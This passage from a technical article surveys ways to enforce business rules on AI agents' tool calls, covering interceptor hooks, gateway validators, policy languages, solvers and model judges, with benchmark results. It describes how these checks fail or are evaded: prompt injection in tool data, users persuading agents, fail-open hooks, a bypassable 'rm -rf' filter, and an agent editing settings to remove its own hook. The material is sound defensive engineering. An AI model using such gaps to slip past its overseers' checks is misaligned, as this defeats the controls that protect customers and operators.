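The insurance example has a subtler version of the same weakness. The enrolment tool requires the customer to have reviewed the plan, but the code marks a plan as reviewed when it sends the details to the model. The agent might summarise those details badly or not pass them on to the customer at all. If the law requires the customer to see certain terms, the record of the review should come from the page that displays them.

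A check can also go stale, for instance if the passenger boards the first flight after the agent has checked the booking. *Small agents should know what their tools do* requires the agent to read a record before changing it, but doesn't limit how long before. Giving the token a short lifetime reduces the risk, but a booking can still change within a second. The version comparison in the pseudocode removes the risk for anything stored in the booking, because the comparison and the refund happen in one transaction. Facts stored elsewhere need their own test. Das, for example, also records which version of the policy was in force, so an approval issued before a policy change stops working after it.

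Timing causes another problem when a model requests several tools at once, as many frameworks allow. In LangGraph, tools that run in the same step all read the state as it was when the step began. If the agent requests a plan's details and enrolment together, the enrolment tool rejects the call because the details call has not yet registered. This false block is harmless, but two simultaneous refunds with the same token would be worse. If the tool checked the token in one operation and deleted it in another, both refunds might pass the check before the token was deleted. The reply to Eniola recommends switching off parallel calls for this kind of tool, but the posted code mentions the setting only in a comment.

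### What the experiments found

AgentOrca measures how well models follow a required order that appears only in the prompt. It has 663 tasks set in a bank, a motor vehicle office, a library, a healthcare provider and an online market. Li and colleagues wrote each rule twice, as text for the agent and as code that works out the correct result. An agent passes a task only if it breaks no rule, leaves the database in the correct state and makes every required verification call before the action. The last condition excludes agents that skip the verification and happen to guess right.

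GPT-4o passed 69% of the tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 49% and Llama 3.1 70B 31%. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 passed 92%, but Li and colleagues tested it only on the healthcare tasks because of its cost. These models are now old, so their pass rates are a poor guide to current agents, but pressure from users may still affect newer models. When simulated users tried to talk the agent out of a rule, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pass rate in healthcare fell to 25%. A check in code avoids this problem because its result doesn't depend on the user's arguments.

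Li and colleagues used their code only to grade the agents' work, while Lim and colleagues tested enforcement on 97 banking tasks from τ-Knowledge. The agent had to verify the customer's identity before changing any record. They first enforced this rule with a state machine of the type described above, which had seven main phases from greeting to completion and blocked the agent from the execution phase until the customer was verified. They then built a much simpler version in which the agent had all its tools and no phases. If the agent requested a change before a successful verification, a check intercepted the call and returned an instruction to verify first.

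The table shows the results for DeepSeek-v4-Pro, with the relevant bank documents already in the prompt.

| Agent | Tasks with a change before verification | Tasks completed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No added structure | 4.3% | 46.2% |
| State machine | 4.4% | 20.0% |
| Check on each change | 0% | 49.0% |

The agent made 467 changes across the whole test, and none came before verification, as expected, because the check makes such a change impossible. The completion rate is more informative because the check could have left agents stuck, but it did not. The difference between 49.0% and 46.2% is within the noise. Lim and colleagues ran each task once and tested this version on one model, so the result needs to be repeated with more runs and other models.

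The state machine failed to enforce the rule because it controlled the phase of the conversation, not the change. Its code inferred the phase from the state of the conversation and was sometimes wrong. If the model requested a change while the code classified the conversation as being in its advisory or confirmation phase, the change went through. With DeepSeek-v4-Flash, when the agent had to search for the documents itself, the state machine introduced violations in six tasks where the plain agent had none.

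Phases did help a model that often skipped verification. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke the rule in 41.7% of tasks without added structure and in 11.7% with the state machine, but its completion rate also fell from 25.0% to 5.3%. Violation rates also depend on the simulated customer. Qwen3.5-Flash broke the rule in 32.0% of tasks when a weak model played the customer and in 10.4% when a stronger one did, so rates from studies with different simulators are not comparable.

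With the documents supplied, the state machine significantly lowered the completion rate for four of the five models that Lim and colleagues tested. The fixed order may not be the only cause, because the same state machine also managed a queue of requests, limited retries and made the model answer again when its response had the wrong form. A better-designed workflow might reduce the completion rate much less.

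### When the task needs another order

That state machine sorted the customer's requests with five keyword rules, one of which put credit-limit increases before disputes. The bank's actual rule was that a limit increase requires no pending dispute. Raising the limit first is therefore correct if the customer wants to open a new dispute, but wrong if a dispute is already open, because the bank has to resolve it before raising the limit. A precondition on the increase that no dispute is pending handles both cases.

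The airline has a similar problem if its refund tool always requires a cancelled booking. A passenger whose card was charged twice for one ticket is owed a refund and still wants to fly. A strict sequence would block the refund, or lead the agent to cancel a valid booking to get past the check. The precondition should be either a cancelled booking or a duplicate charge in the records.

A dependency can also apply too early in the conversation. Salesforce's main example sends every unverified customer to the identity step first, even one who only wants an answer to a common question. An airline customer would have to prove their identity just to ask about the baggage allowance. Salesforce's documentation also shows how to attach a requirement to a single part of the agent, which is better when only some requests need it.

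Order can also be too rigid when a customer asks for two unrelated things. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, address this with a small language for describing permitted sequences of calls. In their notation, a policy for a customer who wants both a refund and a different seat might be:

```
(check_refund . refund) || (find_seats . change_seat)
```

The dot means one call must follow the other, and the double bar lets the two sequences mix in any order. The agent may look for seats while the customer thinks about the refund, but it cannot pay before checking. Sapien can also compare a call with earlier results. If a user asks an agent to refund the person who sent them money last week, the policy can require the agent to read the transactions first and then pay only a sender and an amount that appear in them.

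In Sapien, a language model writes a new policy for each task from the user's request and the tools' documentation, before the agent reads anything that an attacker could have planted. Tiffany and colleagues tested it with four models on two benchmarks. The agents' success rates stayed within a few percent of unrestricted agents' rates, which suggests that enforcing order need not lower success much when the policy allows every reasonable sequence. When an attacker fully controlled the agent, the policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of planted instructions, and 62–85% in Toolathlon, which has longer tasks.

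No designer will foresee every legitimate order of steps, so the tool that hands the conversation to staff should have no preconditions. Lim and colleagues counted a transfer to a human agent as a change to the records, so their check would presumably block the transfer until the customer had passed verification. A customer who has lost access to the account may be unable to pass, and probably needs a person most.

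## Interceptors in the agent's framework

The check that worked best in Lim and colleagues' banking test was an interceptor that stopped any change to a record until the agent had verified the customer. Interceptors can enforce many other rules too. They run in the framework, so a developer can add one without changing the tools, and a single interceptor can cover every tool the framework runs.

### One refund on its way to the tool

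Suppose a customer tells the airline's agent that a supervisor has approved a refund of $1,200, when the policy allows $120. In response, the model produces a call to the refund tool with the booking number and the $1,200 amount. No money has moved yet, because the call is only text. The framework reads the call, pauses and gives the interceptor the tool's name, the arguments and the available session data, such as who is logged in. The interceptor applies its rules and returns one of four answers.

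| Answer | What the framework does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Runs the tool as requested | The refund is for $120. |
| Refuse | Skips the tool and gives the model a reason | The refund is for $1,200. |
| Modify | Runs the tool with different arguments | The call lacks the customer's account number. |
| Ask | Holds the call until a person decides | The refund is large but may be justified. |

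Modifying a call needs the most care. If the interceptor cut a refund from $1,200 to $120 without telling the agent, the agent might tell the customer that $1,200 was on its way. Refusing the call and telling the agent the limit avoids this. Modification is better for arguments the model has no reason to set. For example, the interceptor can fill in the account number from the login session, so the agent can't send one customer's refund to another.

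### What a false story can change

The story about the supervisor does not affect the decision, because the interceptor compares the amount with the booking record and never reads the conversation. Someone who misleads the model can get it to propose any call, but every proposal has to pass the same check.

This protection depends on keeping the inputs to the check out of the model's control. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a framework built around such checks. In one of its examples, a support agent may send a reply to a customer only if the call's `confidence` argument is at least 0.9. The model supplies that number, so a text that makes the model wrongly confident also gets the reply past the check. The `user_confirmed` argument discussed earlier has the same weakness.

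Claude Code lets developers have a Claude model judge a proposed tool call. A check like this is useful for rules that ordinary code can't evaluate, but text planted in the call's arguments may mislead the checking model as well as the agent's own.

### The decision function and the order of rules

Jin and colleagues write the decision as a function of four inputs:

$$D(\text{tool}, \text{arguments}, \text{state}, \text{policy}) \in \{\text{allow}, \text{ask}, \text{refuse}\}$$

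The state is the session's, and the policy is the set of rules in force. Each rule tests the tool's name, the arguments and the state, and specifies an outcome. A rule matches a call if all three tests pass.

Several rules can match the same call, so the framework needs an order of precedence. Jin and colleagues use this one:

1. Refuse the call if it is on a built-in list of unsafe actions.
2. Refuse it if the session is read-only and the tool can change something.
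3. Refuse it if it matches a ban set for this particular run.
4. Otherwise, apply the first matching rule written by the user or the host application.
5. If there is none, apply the first matching rule of the general permission mode.
6. If no rule matches, ask a person if the tool is marked as needing confirmation, and allow the call if it isn't.

The hard prohibitions come first so that no later rule can cancel them. A developer who writes "allow all shell commands in this folder" is probably thinking of tests and builds, not of a command that wipes the disk.

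The fourth step doesn't have this protection, because the first match decides. Suppose the airline's rules allow any refund under $200 and, further down the list, forbid refunds on bookings under investigation for fraud. A $150 refund on a suspect booking matches the permission first, so the agent can pay it. The airline could move the ban to the third step. A more robust solution is to rank the outcomes as allow < ask < refuse and apply the strictest one among all the matching rules:

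$$D = \max \{\text{outcome}(r) : r \text{ matches the call}\}$$

The order of the list then makes no difference, and adding a broad permission cannot weaken a narrow ban. But exceptions become harder to write. If the policy forbids cancelling basic-economy tickets except when the airline has changed the flight, the exception has to go inside the ban, because a separate permission would have no effect.

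The sixth step is also risky because a known tool runs if it matches no rule and has no confirmation mark, even though Jin and colleagues describe their procedure as refusing calls when authority is ambiguous. If someone adds a second refund tool and forgets the mark, the agent can use it freely. A safer default is to refuse any tool that the policy doesn't mention.

If the function includes the session's state, it can enforce limits across several calls, such as a maximum of $120 in refunds per conversation. But when a model requests several tools at once, Jin and colleagues' algorithm decides on all the calls before it runs any of them. Two $80 refunds would both pass, because neither has been paid when the interceptor checks the other. To prevent this, the interceptor has to subtract each refund from the allowance when it approves the call.

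### A hook for the refund agent

Many frameworks let developers add their own interceptors as hooks, which are pieces of code that the framework runs at fixed points in its loop. In Claude Code and Anthropic's toolkit for building other agents, the hook that runs before a tool call is named `PreToolUse`. A hook for the refund tool could look like this:

```
async def check_refund(input_data, tool_use_id, context):
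    args = input_data["tool_input"]
    booking = find(args["booking_id"])
    limit = refund_limit(booking)        # 0 if no refund is due
    if 0 < args["amount"] <= limit:
        return {}                        # no objection
    return {"hookSpecificOutput": {
        "hookEventName": "PreToolUse",
        "permissionDecision": "deny",
        "permissionDecisionReason":
            f"The policy allows at most ${limit} on this booking."}}

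options = ClaudeAgentOptions(hooks={"PreToolUse": [
    HookMatcher(matcher="mcp__airline__refund", hooks=[check_refund])]})
```

When the model requests $1,200, the framework passes the tool's name and arguments to the hook. The hook looks up the booking, finds a limit of $120 and returns "deny" with the reason. The framework does not run the refund tool, and the model receives the message "The policy allows at most $120 on this booking." If the model then requests $120, the hook returns an empty result. According to Anthropic's hook reference, this leaves the call to the normal permission rules. If the airline has set those rules to require approval for every refund, a member of staff still has to approve this one.

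The matcher in the last line is the pattern that determines which tools the hook covers, and here it has to be the tool's full name. If a developer shortens it to `mcp__airline`, expecting to cover every tool on the airline's server, Claude Code treats that as an exact name, finds no such tool and never runs the hook. The simplest way to find this mistake is to try a forbidden refund and check that the hook refuses it.

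Rules about shell commands are harder to write than rules about numbers, because the argument is a small program. An example script from Anthropic blocks any command containing `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything in it, but allows `rm -fr`, which does the same thing. Anthropic also describes the filter that selects which shell commands reach a hook as best-effort, and recommends the permission system for hard bans.

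Claude Code normally picks up changes to its settings files during a session, so an agent that can edit those files may be able to remove its own hook. Administrators can prevent this by placing hooks in managed settings, where user and project settings cannot disable them. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Hooks Explained*, a hook's refusal holds even in the mode that skips permission prompts, but a hook's approval cannot override a ban in the settings. Claude Code therefore follows the strictest-outcome rule here.

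### Hooks in other frameworks

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, has a general hook that runs before any tool and separate hooks for shell commands, tools on MCP servers and reading files. Agentic Software Engineering, an online guide, shows the same deletion hook set up in Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. All three keep their hooks in a JSON file in the project, but the field names and the format of the hook's response differ, so a developer can't copy a hook from one to another without changing it.

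A hook's answer may also have less effect than its name suggests. In the forum thread *The cursor hooks did not execute as expected*, a user had written a hook that returned "ask" for dangerous shell commands. The reply confirmed a known bug in which Cursor enforced only "deny". In the mode that runs everything automatically, Cursor ignored "ask" and ran the command. *Support authoritative `allow`, `deny`, and `ask` verdicts from hooks*, a feature request by ragnoroct, describes the same limitation. Cursor may have fixed this since, but a developer should test every answer a hook can give.

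LangChain, a widely used library for building agents, offers a callback that runs when a tool starts. Researchers have also attached interceptors deeper in its agent loop. If a framework has no convenient hook, an interceptor can replace part of the library while the program runs. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) does this for 14 frameworks, including the OpenAI and LangChain libraries. The developer adds two lines of code and leaves the rest of the agent unchanged.

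### AgentSpec's rule language

People who know a refund policy well often can't read Python, which makes it hard for them to check a hook. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, propose a small language for writing rules in a more readable form. Each rule has a trigger, a list of conditions called predicates, and an enforcement. Their introductory example concerns an agent that can send money:

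```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check
    !is_to_family_member
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". Before any transfer, the program checks whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, asks the user to confirm. A rule with several predicates takes effect only if all of them are true. A change in the agent's surroundings or the end of its task can also trigger a rule. Besides asking the user, a rule can stop the agent, run a prepared action, or tell the model which rule it broke and have it plan again.

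The rule is easy to read because the difficult part is in `is_to_family_member`, an ordinary function that somebody still has to write. In the example, the user asks the agent to send $100 to Bob, the user's son. If the function compares only first names, a new colleague called Bob will also count as family.

Wang and colleagues tested the language with three kinds of agent. They gave the first, which writes and runs Python code, 750 risky instructions, such as copying sensitive files. It tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of those programs. They report a detection rate above 90%, but this appears to exclude two categories in which the agent's code lacked the flaw the instruction asked for. They inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 harmless, so about one alarm in six was false. These rules referred flagged programs to a person, so a false alarm interrupted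 the task but didn't make it fail.

The second agent controlled a robot doing household tasks. Without rules, it carried out hazardous instructions in nine of ten categories, including 78.57% of those that involved breaking or dropping things. It carried out none once the rules were added. Its success on safe tasks fell slightly, from 58.62% to 54.26%, because the rules again blocked some safe actions. A single rule prevented 96 hazardous cases by letting the robot pour only into objects on a short list, such as houseplants, so nobody had to anticipate every object that water might damage.

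The third was a self-driving system, which obeyed traffic law in all eight test scenarios. Since the rules came from earlier work on the same scenarios, this result mainly confirms that the language can express those rules.

Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules from examples. These rules caught 87.26% of risky programs in cases the model had not seen. However, o1 sometimes turned vague guidance into a blanket ban. When told to prevent unsafe results from pouring liquids, it prohibited all pouring, including watering plants.

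Checking the predicates took 1 to 3 milliseconds on average, while a typical run lasted 10 to 25 seconds. The checking time doesn't include waiting for a person or for the model to plan again.

### Scanning for attacks and enforcing limits

AEGIS looks for signs of an attack in the text of a call's arguments. It extracts all of this text, including text nested up to 32 levels deep, and compares it with 22 patterns for techniques such as SQL injection, in which an attacker slips extra commands into a database query. It then checks the call against the developer's policies. It blocks calls that break a policy and holds high-risk calls for up to five minutes while a person decides whether to allow them.

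Yuan and colleagues report that AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks in their test set. They assembled the set from documented techniques, which AEGIS's patterns are designed to find, so the result is weak evidence of how well it blocks new attacks. The false-block rate of 1.2% (6 of 500 harmless calls) is more informative. All six were legitimate database queries containing "OR", which is also common in SQL injection. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds.

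The patterns would not help with the airline's main problem. A call for a forbidden $1,200 refund contains a booking number and an amount, and neither looks like an attack. A policy could cap the amount, but the right cap depends on the booking's details, which aren't in the call.

Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, starts from what an agent may do. Each agent has a "passport", a signed record of the actions it may take and its limits, such as the largest payment. A separate set of rules covers each type of action. Before each tool call, the system evaluates

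$$\text{authorize}(T, P, \Pi) \to (D, L)$$

where $T$ is the call, $P$ the passport, $\Pi$ the rules, $D$ the decision and $L$ a signed log entry. The system refuses any action that the passport doesn't list. It also refuses if it can't find rules for the action or if any rule is broken.

One published rule set for refunds requires an amount, a currency and a reason code, and compares them with the limits in the passport. This stops a refund of $10,000, but the rules can't read outside records, so they would allow a $100 refund on a nonrefundable ticket. The model also chooses the reason code, so it can pick one from the permitted list to get a refund through. The hook shown above can enforce the airline's policy because it reads the booking.

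Uchibeke tested the system in a public contest with a $5,000 prize, in which participants tried to talk a banking agent into unauthorised transfers. At the easiest level, where the rules allowed almost everything, they succeeded in 74.6% of 788 attempts. At the hardest level, none of 879 attempts succeeded. In several sessions, the participant got the model to request the transfer, but the rules blocked it. This is good evidence that persuading a model doesn't change a decision made in code.

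The comparison is much weaker evidence of how well the system would work in a real bank. At the hardest level, the passport listed no permitted actions and set a limit of $0, so the agent couldn't have made a legitimate transfer either. Uchibeke doesn't report how often the system wrongly blocks actions. Participants also chose their own level, and Uchibeke founded the company that develops the system. A more useful test would let the agent pay a few recipients up to a limit, then count the forbidden payments the system allows and the legitimate ones it blocks.

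The median decision took 53 milliseconds on the company's servers, excluding network time. Running the check locally took 174 milliseconds, because each check started a new Python process. Both times are short compared with the seconds a language model often needs to produce a call.

### When the interceptor itself fails

An interceptor can crash, time out or lose its connection to the booking database, so the developer has to decide whether it then fails open (allows the action) or fails closed (blocks it).

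Claude Code's script hooks mostly fail open by default, meaning that a tool call goes ahead if the script checking it fails. A script blocks a call by returning the number 2 as its exit code when it finishes. If it returns 1, the usual code for failure on Unix systems, Claude Code reports an error and runs the tool anyway. The same happens if the script takes too long or the developer mistyped its location. A policy script that crashes every time therefore lets every call through. A notice appears in the transcript, but there may be nobody reading it while an airline's agent serves customers.

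Developers can change this with the setting `onFailure: "block"`, which Anthropic added in a later version. Hooks written as functions in its agent toolkit, like the refund hook above, already refuse the call if they time out. Cursor has a similar setting called `failClosed`. According to the reference page *cursor hooks api*, a broken hook lets the action through when this setting is off. Uchibeke's system is fail-closed unless an operator changes it, and it logs the change.

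The better choice depends on the cost of each mistake. Let $q$ be the share of calls during a failure that the policy forbids, $h$ the average loss from allowing one of them, and $b$ the average loss from blocking a legitimate call. Failing closed is cheaper when

$$q h > (1 - q) b$$

As an invented example, suppose 2% of requested refunds are improper and each costs the airline $400. Failing open then loses an average of $8 per call. If each proper refund that is blocked takes $5 of staff time to sort out, failing closed loses an average of $4.90 per call, which is fairly close. For looking up the customer's own booking, $h$ is small and failing open may be reasonable, but $h$ is much larger for a payment that the airline can't recover.

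The calculation changes if someone can cause the failure deliberately, because $q$ is then close to 1. In Uchibeke's contest, the system refused 173 calls because they had missing fields or values of the wrong type. Uchibeke attributes these to participants sending malformed requests on purpose. A fail-open check would have passed the calls on to the tool. An attacker can try something similar against AEGIS by putting text too deep for its scanner to reach, and AEGIS treats such calls as suspicious.

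Failing closed also requires a message that explains the refusal. If the booking database is down, the refund hook should catch the error and return a refusal stating that the check is unavailable. The agent can then pass the customer to a member of staff. Without that message, the agent may tell customers that they aren't entitled to a refund when nobody has checked.

### Checks before and after the call

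Frameworks also let developers run code after a tool has finished, but a check at that point can't prevent the action. Yuan and colleagues give the example of an agent that summarises customer feedback. An instruction hidden in the feedback leads the model to send a database command that deletes the audit log. A monitoring tool that records completed calls would note the deletion only after the log was gone. Similarly, a Claude Code hook that runs after a tool can report a violation to the model but can't stop the call.

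A check that starts before a tool call can block it only if the framework waits for the result. If a Claude Code hook leaves the decision to a background process and exits, a refusal from that process may arrive too late for the framework to act on it.

Checks after a tool runs are still needed for things nobody can know in advance. A developer can test code after the agent edits it, or remove card numbers from a tool's output before the model reads them. At the airline, checking after the refund that the records show one payment of $120 could detect a faulty tool that paid twice.

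Whether such a check can also repair the damage depends on the action. The airline can often reinstate a cancelled booking if the seat is still free, but it may never recover a refund that the customer has spent. The airline could hold each refund for an hour so that a later check has time to stop the payment.

Logs from both stages can also reveal calls that escaped the interceptor. Jin and colleagues require three events for every tool that runs, in a fixed order:

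$$e_{\text{decision}} \prec e_{\text{start}} \prec e_{\text{end}}$$

If the log shows that a refund started but contains no earlier decision, the operator should investigate, because either the call bypassed the check or the logging failed.

An interceptor's check can be out of date by the time the call runs, just as a refund token can, especially if a person takes minutes to approve the call. Jin and colleagues' algorithm runs an approved call without applying the rules again. The airline should repeat the check after approval, or have the interceptor add the booking's version number to the call so that the refund tool can compare it with the current one.

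## Validators outside the agent

An interceptor is part of the agent's own software. If the airline rebuilds its agent in another framework, it has to rewrite the refund check, and an airline with five agents may have five versions of it. An external validator makes the decision in a separate process. The agent usually reaches its tools through a gateway, a server that sends each tool call to the validator and forwards it to the tool only if the validator approves it.

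### What changes when the check moves out

The main gain is that the agent no longer needs the password to the payment system, because the gateway can hold it and add it to a refund request after the validator approves. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a monitor for AI agents that can do this for web requests. Suppose planted text leads the agent to write a program that calls the payment system directly. An interceptor on the refund tool would never run, but the payment system would reject the call because it lacks the password. The agent still needs a token to identify itself to the gateway, but that token only works for calls that the policy allows.

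One policy can also serve many agents. According to Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies*, a single gateway and policy engine can govern agents from several projects in the same region. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a comparable service. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) says that security and compliance teams can change the rules without modifying any agent's code. But a mistake in the shared policy affects every agent at once, and if the validator breaks and the gateway fails closed, all of them stop.

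The check also keeps working if developers switch frameworks. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes enforcement at a gateway outside the agent's code, which works the same way however the developers built the agent. It covers only calls that go through the gateway.

### A refund request through a gateway

AWS's documentation follows a refund of $450 on order 12345. The agent sends the gateway the tool's name, the arguments and an access token. The gateway turns these into an authorization request in Cedar, an open-source language for access rules that AWS developed. AWS lists the parts of the request:

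| Part | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Principal (who is asking) | `user-123` | The access token |
| Action | `RefundTool__process_refund` | The tool's name |
| Resource | The gateway | The gateway itself |
| Context | Order 12345, amount 450 | The arguments the model wrote |

The policy engine, the program that evaluates the rules, then compares the request with the company's policies. A simplified rule for the airline might be:

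```
permit (
    principal,
    action == Action::"process_refund",
    resource == Gateway::"airline"
) when {
    principal.hasTag("role") &&
    principal.getTag("role") == "refunds" &&
    context.input.amount <= 500
};
```

The role comes from the access token, so the model can't give itself the right role by claiming it. A refund of $450 meets all the conditions. The engine returns "allow", the gateway calls the refund tool, and the result goes back to the agent. No rule applies to a refund of $1,200. Cedar refuses any request that no permit rule covers, as *RAISE* (2026) notes, so the gateway returns a refusal and the refund tool never receives the call.

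Cedar also catches some mistakes while people are writing rules. It compares each rule with a list of the application's users, actions and data, and *AutoCedar* (2026) explains that this check covers every name in the rule. A misspelled tool name would therefore produce an error, whereas in Claude Code it would silently disable a hook. The check can't catch a rule that is valid but wrong. For example, AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes a limit of "$500 or less", but the example rule tests `amount < 500` and would refuse a refund of exactly $500.

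A fixed limit would not work well for the airline, because the right amount depends on the booking. Cedar does not retain information between requests, and *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) names this as a limitation for rules about the order of actions. Companies often connect Cedar to a store of facts about their users and resources. The airline could have the gateway look up the booking and add the permitted amount to the context. As with an interceptor, the agent must not supply that amount.

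### Policy engines and the Model Context Protocol

Many agents now reach their tools through servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard that lets an agent use tools from different suppliers in the same way. Each server describes its tools and runs the calls. Microsoft argues that the protocol has no built-in step that checks whether the agent may make a particular call with particular arguments.

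Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which was in public preview in April 2026, checks tool calls between the agent and the servers. It evaluates each call and the identity of the agent making it against a set of rules, then allows the call, refuses it or asks for approval. Companies write the rules in Cedar, YAML (a common format for settings files) or Rego, the language of a policy engine called Open Policy Agent. The toolkit also scans tool descriptions before the model reads them, because a malicious server can hide instructions there.

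Checking a typical set of rules took less than a millisecond per call in Microsoft's own tests. Microsoft offers less evidence that the toolkit prevents violations. In an internal test with 45 attacks and 15 legitimate requests, an agent with only safety instructions in its prompt had a violation rate of 26.67%, but the announcement doesn't give the rate with the toolkit on. A deterministic engine always returns the same decision for the same request, so its errors come from wrong rules or inputs, which a company has to test for itself.

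The toolkit also checks each call separately. It does not yet detect a series of permitted calls that together do something the company forbids, such as splitting one large refund into several small ones.

### Checking a call against its history

FORGE handles such cases by recording what happened before the call. It keeps a graph of messages, tool calls and results, with an arrow from each event to any later event that it may have influenced. The rules are in Datalog, a logic language originally developed for querying databases. Palumbo and colleagues use the example of an email that might leak secrets:

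```
Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Tainted(d).
Deny(a)    :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if". An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event, so the label spreads along the arrows through any number of steps. FORGE blocks an email to someone outside the company if both untrusted text and secret data may have influenced it. The same email would be fine if it drew only on public documents, but checking the call alone would not show what it drew on.

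Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The agents had the written policy in their prompts both with and without FORGE. With FORGE, average success on airline tasks rose from 74.7% to 81.5%. GPT-5.2 improved the most, from 63.0% to 77.5%, while Gemini fell from 82.5% to 81.0%. On retail tasks, the average rose only from 86.3% to 87.4%, which makes sense because the retail tools already enforce much of their policy. With 32 agents running at once, the median decision took 0.19 milliseconds on the server and 0.72 milliseconds as measured from the agent.

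Security rules interfered more with legitimate work. On AgentDojo, which tests agents with planted instructions, FORGE cut the attack success rate from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the share of legitimate tasks completed also fell, from 83.7% to 62.5%. These rules required evidence that the user had asked for each action, and such evidence is not always available for legitimate actions.

### Solvers that look for a contradiction

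A solver is a program that takes a set of logical conditions and determines whether any combination of values satisfies all of them. Winston, Winston and Just (2026), in *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, used a solver called Z3 to check an airline agent's calls. They translated the written policy into logical constraints with the help of a language model and corrected the result by hand. When the agent proposes a call, GPT-4o reads the conversation and the arguments and fills in the values that the constraints need, such as the fare class and the time since booking. If $P$ stands for the policy, $F$ for those facts and $c$ for the call, the call runs when

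$$P \land F \land \text{allowed}(c) \ \text{ is satisfiable}$$

If the solver finds a contradiction, the agent receives the conflicting constraints as an explanation and has up to three attempts to revise its plan.

This test gives the agent the benefit of the doubt. If GPT-4o fails to extract a value, the solver may choose any value that makes the call legal. It also has a problem with incomplete rules. In one of the early translations, the policy stated that a customer may cancel within 24 hours of booking, but not that a later cancellation needs another justification. A cancellation after three days contradicted nothing, so the solver allowed it. A stricter design would also require that

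$$P \land F \land \lnot\,\text{allowed}(c) \ \text{ is unsatisfiable}$$

The facts have to prove that the call is allowed. The late cancellation would fail this test because nothing in the policy permits it. Missing values would wrongly block some calls instead of letting violations through, which is usually the better mistake for a refund. Winston and colleagues instead tightened the constraints by hand.

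On the 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench, about half of the unchecked agent's changes to the records were invalid. With the solver, 29% were invalid, but the agent also made fewer correct changes, and overall success improved only slightly. Results were more consistent with the solver. Requiring four successful runs in a row instead of one lowered the success rate by 26% with it and by 40% without it. Winston and colleagues don't report how long a check takes. Most of the delay probably comes from GPT-4o, since it has to do an extraction for every checked call.

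A solver has little advantage over the short functions that Reddy and colleagues placed in front of the same tools when it checks a single call with known facts, but it is more useful when there are many possibilities to rule out. *Soteria* (2026) has the agent write its whole plan, then verifies every path through it. The verifier checks that each tool call meets its preconditions, that the plan can't get stuck and that no possible run breaks the policy. If one branch of a plan cancels a booking without confirming that the fare allows it, the plan would fail verification before the agent had changed anything.

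### Language models as judges

Some rules require the validator to interpret the conversation. An airline might waive a fee for bereaved customers, but booking records don't show bereavement. Google's semantic governance policies, a preview feature of its Gemini platform, use a language model to judge such cases. The company deploying the agent writes its rules in plain English, up to 5,000 characters for each policy.

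Help Net Security's *Google’s semantic governance policies can block an AI agent’s tool call* describes how the judge compares each tool call proposed by the agent's model with the company's rules and the user's request. If the call passes both checks, the agent receives the model's response unchanged. Otherwise, the agent receives a denial message instead, and the call never runs. In Google's example, a finance agent reads a planning document containing a hidden instruction to delete some drafts. The judge blocks the deletion because the user never requested it, even though the agent has permission to delete files.

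Help Net Security gives no figures for accuracy or delay. It quotes a Google engineer who warns that verdicts may vary and recommends a trial in "dry run" mode, which records verdicts without enforcing them. Google's sample configuration is fail-closed. The judge works from the conversation and the agent's instructions, so if a customer lies about when they bought a ticket and the agent hasn't looked up the booking, the judge may rely on the same false date.

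Other judges differ mainly in how much structure they impose. *PolicyGuard* (2026) gives its judge the full policy and a checklist for the tool being called. The judge returns PASS or BLOCK with a short message to the agent. An unmet checklist item doesn't automatically block the call, since it may not apply to the customer. *PolicyGuide* (2026), a later system from the same researchers, comes with a warning that it is a probabilistic aid and should not be the only control on high-stakes actions.

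*Think Before You Act* (2026) narrows the judge's task further. Its system, JevAct, splits each policy into code and yes-or-no questions. The code checks dates, amounts and anything else in the records, while the questions cover the conversation, such as whether the customer explicitly confirmed a cancellation. A "decision model" answers each question with a probability instead of generating text, and the answer counts as "no" only when the probability of "yes" is 5% or lower.

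An experiment with GPT-4.1 on the 50 airline tasks compared the parts of the system:

| Check before each change to the records | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0% |
| Code and decision model | 72.0% |
| Code alone | 68.0% |
| Decision model alone | 57.1% |
| Every change sent back once, without a check | 50.0% |

Each version ran once, and the gap between 72% and 68% is two tasks. The code seems to account for most of the gain. A separate test checked the decision model's answers on 260 labelled calls. The model flagged 32 of the 101 bad calls and only 2 of the 159 good ones, so its approvals are much less reliable than its refusals. In 42 of the bad calls, the agent had broken none of the rules that the questions checked, because the questions covered the airline's policy and not the details of what the customer wanted.

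The decision model took 2.72 seconds per request on one graphics processor handling four requests at a time. Two ordinary language models of similar size took 4.02 and 6.10 seconds. All three are thousands of times slower than FORGE's decisions.

JevAct also stops checking after two refusals. If the agent proposes a third version, the system runs it unchecked, so that a mistaken judge can't block the agent forever. An agent that keeps requesting a forbidden refund will therefore get it on the third attempt. For payments, the airline should pass the conversation to a member of staff instead of running the third version.

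### When a model extracts facts and a program decides

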